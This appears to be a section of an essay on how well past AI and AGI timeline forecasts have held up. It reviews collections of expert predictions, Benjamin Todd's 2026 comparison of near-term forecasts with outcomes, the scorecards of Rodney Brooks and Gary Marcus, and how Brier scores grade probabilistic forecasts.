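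There were good reasons to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the first human-level machine gets no such feedback. Building the machine may also require new ideas, which are harder to predict than steady engineering progress. As an example, Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859.

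They recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI date. A wider range extends to both earlier and later dates, though critics who cite their study sometimes treat it as a reason to expect AGI later. Armstrong's follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Ray Kurzweil's predictions. It concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that all types of prediction need more uncertainty.

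### Who is in the collections

The argument that experts are always wrong also depends on who the "experts" in these collections are. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts in a widely used collection that contractors working with MIRI had originally assembled. He found that about 70% came from three groups:

- 5 from the first AI scientists, all before 1971
- 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s
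- 23 from people whom one blogger, Alexander Kruel, interviewed in 2011 and 2012

(He counts the remainder as 29, but it must be 19 for the total to come to 65.)

Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg. But they answered more or less the same questions within about a year, so their forecasts are closer to one small survey than to 23 independent predictions. The futurists read and argued with one another, so their dates aren't independent either. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, whose website LessWrong published most of Kruel's interviews, so many of these forecasts came from the compilers' own community.

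The collection is poor evidence that AI researchers have been wrong for 60 years. Most of its forecasts date from the 1990s or later, and many haven't reached their predicted dates, since a typical 20-year forecast from 2011 runs until 2031.

MIRI itself warned that the database used by Armstrong and Sotala probably has too few people who expected a long wait, because such people were less likely to publish a date. They would be missing from the list of forecasters who were right.

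Some collections of forecasts openly select for failures. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), the catalogue of the Boys Who Cried AI site, lets visitors filter forecasts by "closed (falsified)" or "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so it would show a failure rate of 100% however good the forecasters were.

### Eighteen months of near-term forecasts

Since 2022, researchers have collected many forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, so AI forecasters now get some of the feedback their predecessors lacked. In October 2026, Todd, a writer and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened.

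In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype, so he later reviewed the figures in that article and forecasts he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He compared them with forecasts by the panel's other experts, superforecasters and the public, and with some well-known predictions from elsewhere.

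| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
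| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

(The revenue figures are annualised, which means they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, so most of the others were further off. The maths forecast was the least accurate. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to take about 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. An OpenAI system solved one, about the equations of fluid flow, less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

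He gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. On the usual curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be much closer to a high one than it looks.

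Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He says anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

#### How far the pattern holds

An earlier tournament had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 2022 forecasts by 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than the experts. Language models did much better than expected on tests of maths, general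 knowledge and reading.

Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were close. Epoch AI and its partners scored the 421 volunteers who had made predictions for that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one programming test, expecting 88% when the best model reached 81%, and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test, expecting 62% when the result was 82%. They expected revenue of $16 billion for three companies, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share.

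Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, across AI 2027's quantitative predictions, real progress had run at about 75% of the scenario's pace, although the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Company leaders look much worse on AI Forecast Ledger. Of the five forecasts settled there by August 2026, only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. The site picks "the loudest" predictions and grades them as hits or misses, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. Todd's measure is more useful for deciding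 whether to prepare, but the site's is better for judging whether a leader should have named the year they did.

#### Why this doesn't settle the date of AGI

The six misses in Todd's table share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than six independent misses would be. The same acceleration in AI raised the test scores, helped sell the products and led to the solution of the maths problem, so forecasters who missed it were bound to be wrong about several things at once. A slowdown could likewise make the same forecasters too optimistic on several questions.

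Accurate forecasts of test scores and revenue also tell us little about whose date for AGI is better. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about how soon those scores imply AGI will arrive. Epoch AI found that volunteers who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected a longer wait. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

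Todd and most other forecasters had also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Anyone who thinks AGI requires AI to do most people's jobs could accept every number in the table and still expect AGI to take a long time.

### The sceptics' own predictions

Dismissals of AI are as old as the forecasts, and Muehlhauser reviewed two of the earliest. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have. Language models now translate well enough that professionals leave much of the output unchanged. Dreyfus's 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" has held up much better, and Muehlhauser thinks its criticisms of the AI methods of the time were largely correct.

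Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere in his report he made clear that he meant a computer programmed with 1960s methods. The claim is false without that condition, so a critic's prediction, like an enthusiast's, can become wrong when its qualifications are left out.

#### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to grade them every January until 2050, and he has never changed their original wording or dates.

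In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth annual review, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. Most of them take one of three forms. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050.

The form of the predictions helps to explain this. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, at any later time, or never. In mid-2026, Brooks graded seven predictions early because he thought their outcomes were already clear (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and he marked all six correct. The seventh, that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week *by* 2026, was wrong.

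One of the six was that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so Brooks was right that 2026 was too early. But he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic", which it would be if a reader took 2027 as the year he expected electric cars to reach 30%.

Brooks also grades himself, and some of his decisions are debatable. He added a "hemming and hawing" category for products that seem to do what he had said would take much longer, but don't work as companies promised. Waymo's taxis, for example, have no driver, but people in a control centre tell them what to do when they get stuck. The distinction is reasonable, though it lets a sceptic count a forecast as correct after most passengers would say the technology had arrived. To his credit, Brooks dropped the distinction when he graded his forecast about driverless taxis in 50 cities,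 which made that forecast easier to refute.

His 2018 table has no entry for AGI. The closest entry is a robot that understands its own existence and other people's as well as a six-year-old does, which he doesn't expect before 2050. He also predicted that "the next big thing" beyond deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He says large language models fulfilled this prediction, but admits that he didn't know what the big thing would be and was lucky with the date. His scoring is generous, because large language models are themselves deep neural networks.

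Brooks's predictions about robots have been his most reliable. He wrote that by mid-2026 nobody had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home with steps, or carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. The lack of such robots matters for forecasts such as the 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which is for machines that can do every task, including physical work.

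Brooks's view of language models has held up less well. In January 2026 he wrote that they don't answer questions but produce "something that sounds like an answer", and that more training doesn't necessarily improve them, while "boxing things in" does. By September the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 40% to 94%, and a computer had checked OpenAI's proof about fluid flow. Models that produced only plausible-sounding text could not have achieved these results. Brooks could fairly reply that using a program to check every line of a proof is a good example of boxing a model in.

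#### Confident dismissals

Gary Marcus, the critic who told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was not close, says in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. He also predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, his prediction for this year looks likely to hold on most definitions of AGI. His prediction for 2027 is still open, and his remark that few people would publicly disagree is already out of date, since Legg now gives a basic form of AGI a 65% chance before 2028.

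Marcus did worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the coming progress. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI's system solved the Millennium problem 14 months later.

Other dismissals were reversed even sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but two months later described them as "alien tools". Karpathy was judging the software of the day, not forecasting AGI. But weaknesses in this year's models are poor evidence of what AI won't do by 2030.

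People who say that AGI is decades away run even less risk of being proved wrong than those who say 20 years. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near, and nobody can check that for more than 70 years. A claim that AGI won't arrive by 2030 is better because it has a deadline. Adding a probability would improve it further, since "won't" could mean a 1% chance to one sceptic and a 20% chance to another.

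Ege Erdil, who debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026, is a more precise sceptic. Epoch AI says he has argued publicly for a wait of several decades, but he still puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that outdoes every human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

### How to score a probability

Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The outcome will be some evidence of how good that forecast was, though it can't prove it right or wrong. If the system arrives by then, Legg will deserve more credit than someone who said 10%, because he thought it 6.5 times as likely. If it doesn't, the other forecaster will deserve more credit, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance and Legg gave it 35%.

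Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He calls that estimate "woefully off", but things with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. Several of his other forecasts missed in the same direction, which is better evidence that he was too cautious.

Scoring is more informative when there are many forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

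| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 different events a 65% chance each, and 65 of them happen. The forecaster's average Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is about 0.23, and lower is better. A newspaper that reports every one of these forecasts as "will happen" scores 0 on 65 of them and 1 on the other 35, for an average of 0.35. Someone who knew nothing about the events and always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the newspaper's score.

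People can also check whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets up such a test in five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics. Each area has one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. But with so few tasks, even if the probabilities are exactly right and the tasks are independent, AI would manage all five easier ones about a third of the time.

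AGI can arrive only once, and its arrival will settle every forecast at the same time, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it the way a weather forecaster can with rain. The closest substitute is to score the same people on smaller milestones, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to AGI.

Readers can't score a forecast without its probability. Samotsvety's forecast from January 2023 gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026. If the team's milestone doesn't arrive in time, the forecast will score 0.01, which is excellent. A reader who saw only "Human-level AI could be here by 2026" would have no probability to score, and one who took the date as a promise would give the team a 1, the worst possible score.

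The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions wrongly marks as falsified I. J. Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. Good could have meant 55%, which would have left a 45% chance that the century would end without one. Marcus's "pure fantasy" is just as hard to grade. If he meant that Schmidt's forecast had no chance of coming true, he gets the worst possible score, but if he meant it had a 7% chance, he was no more wrong than Todd.
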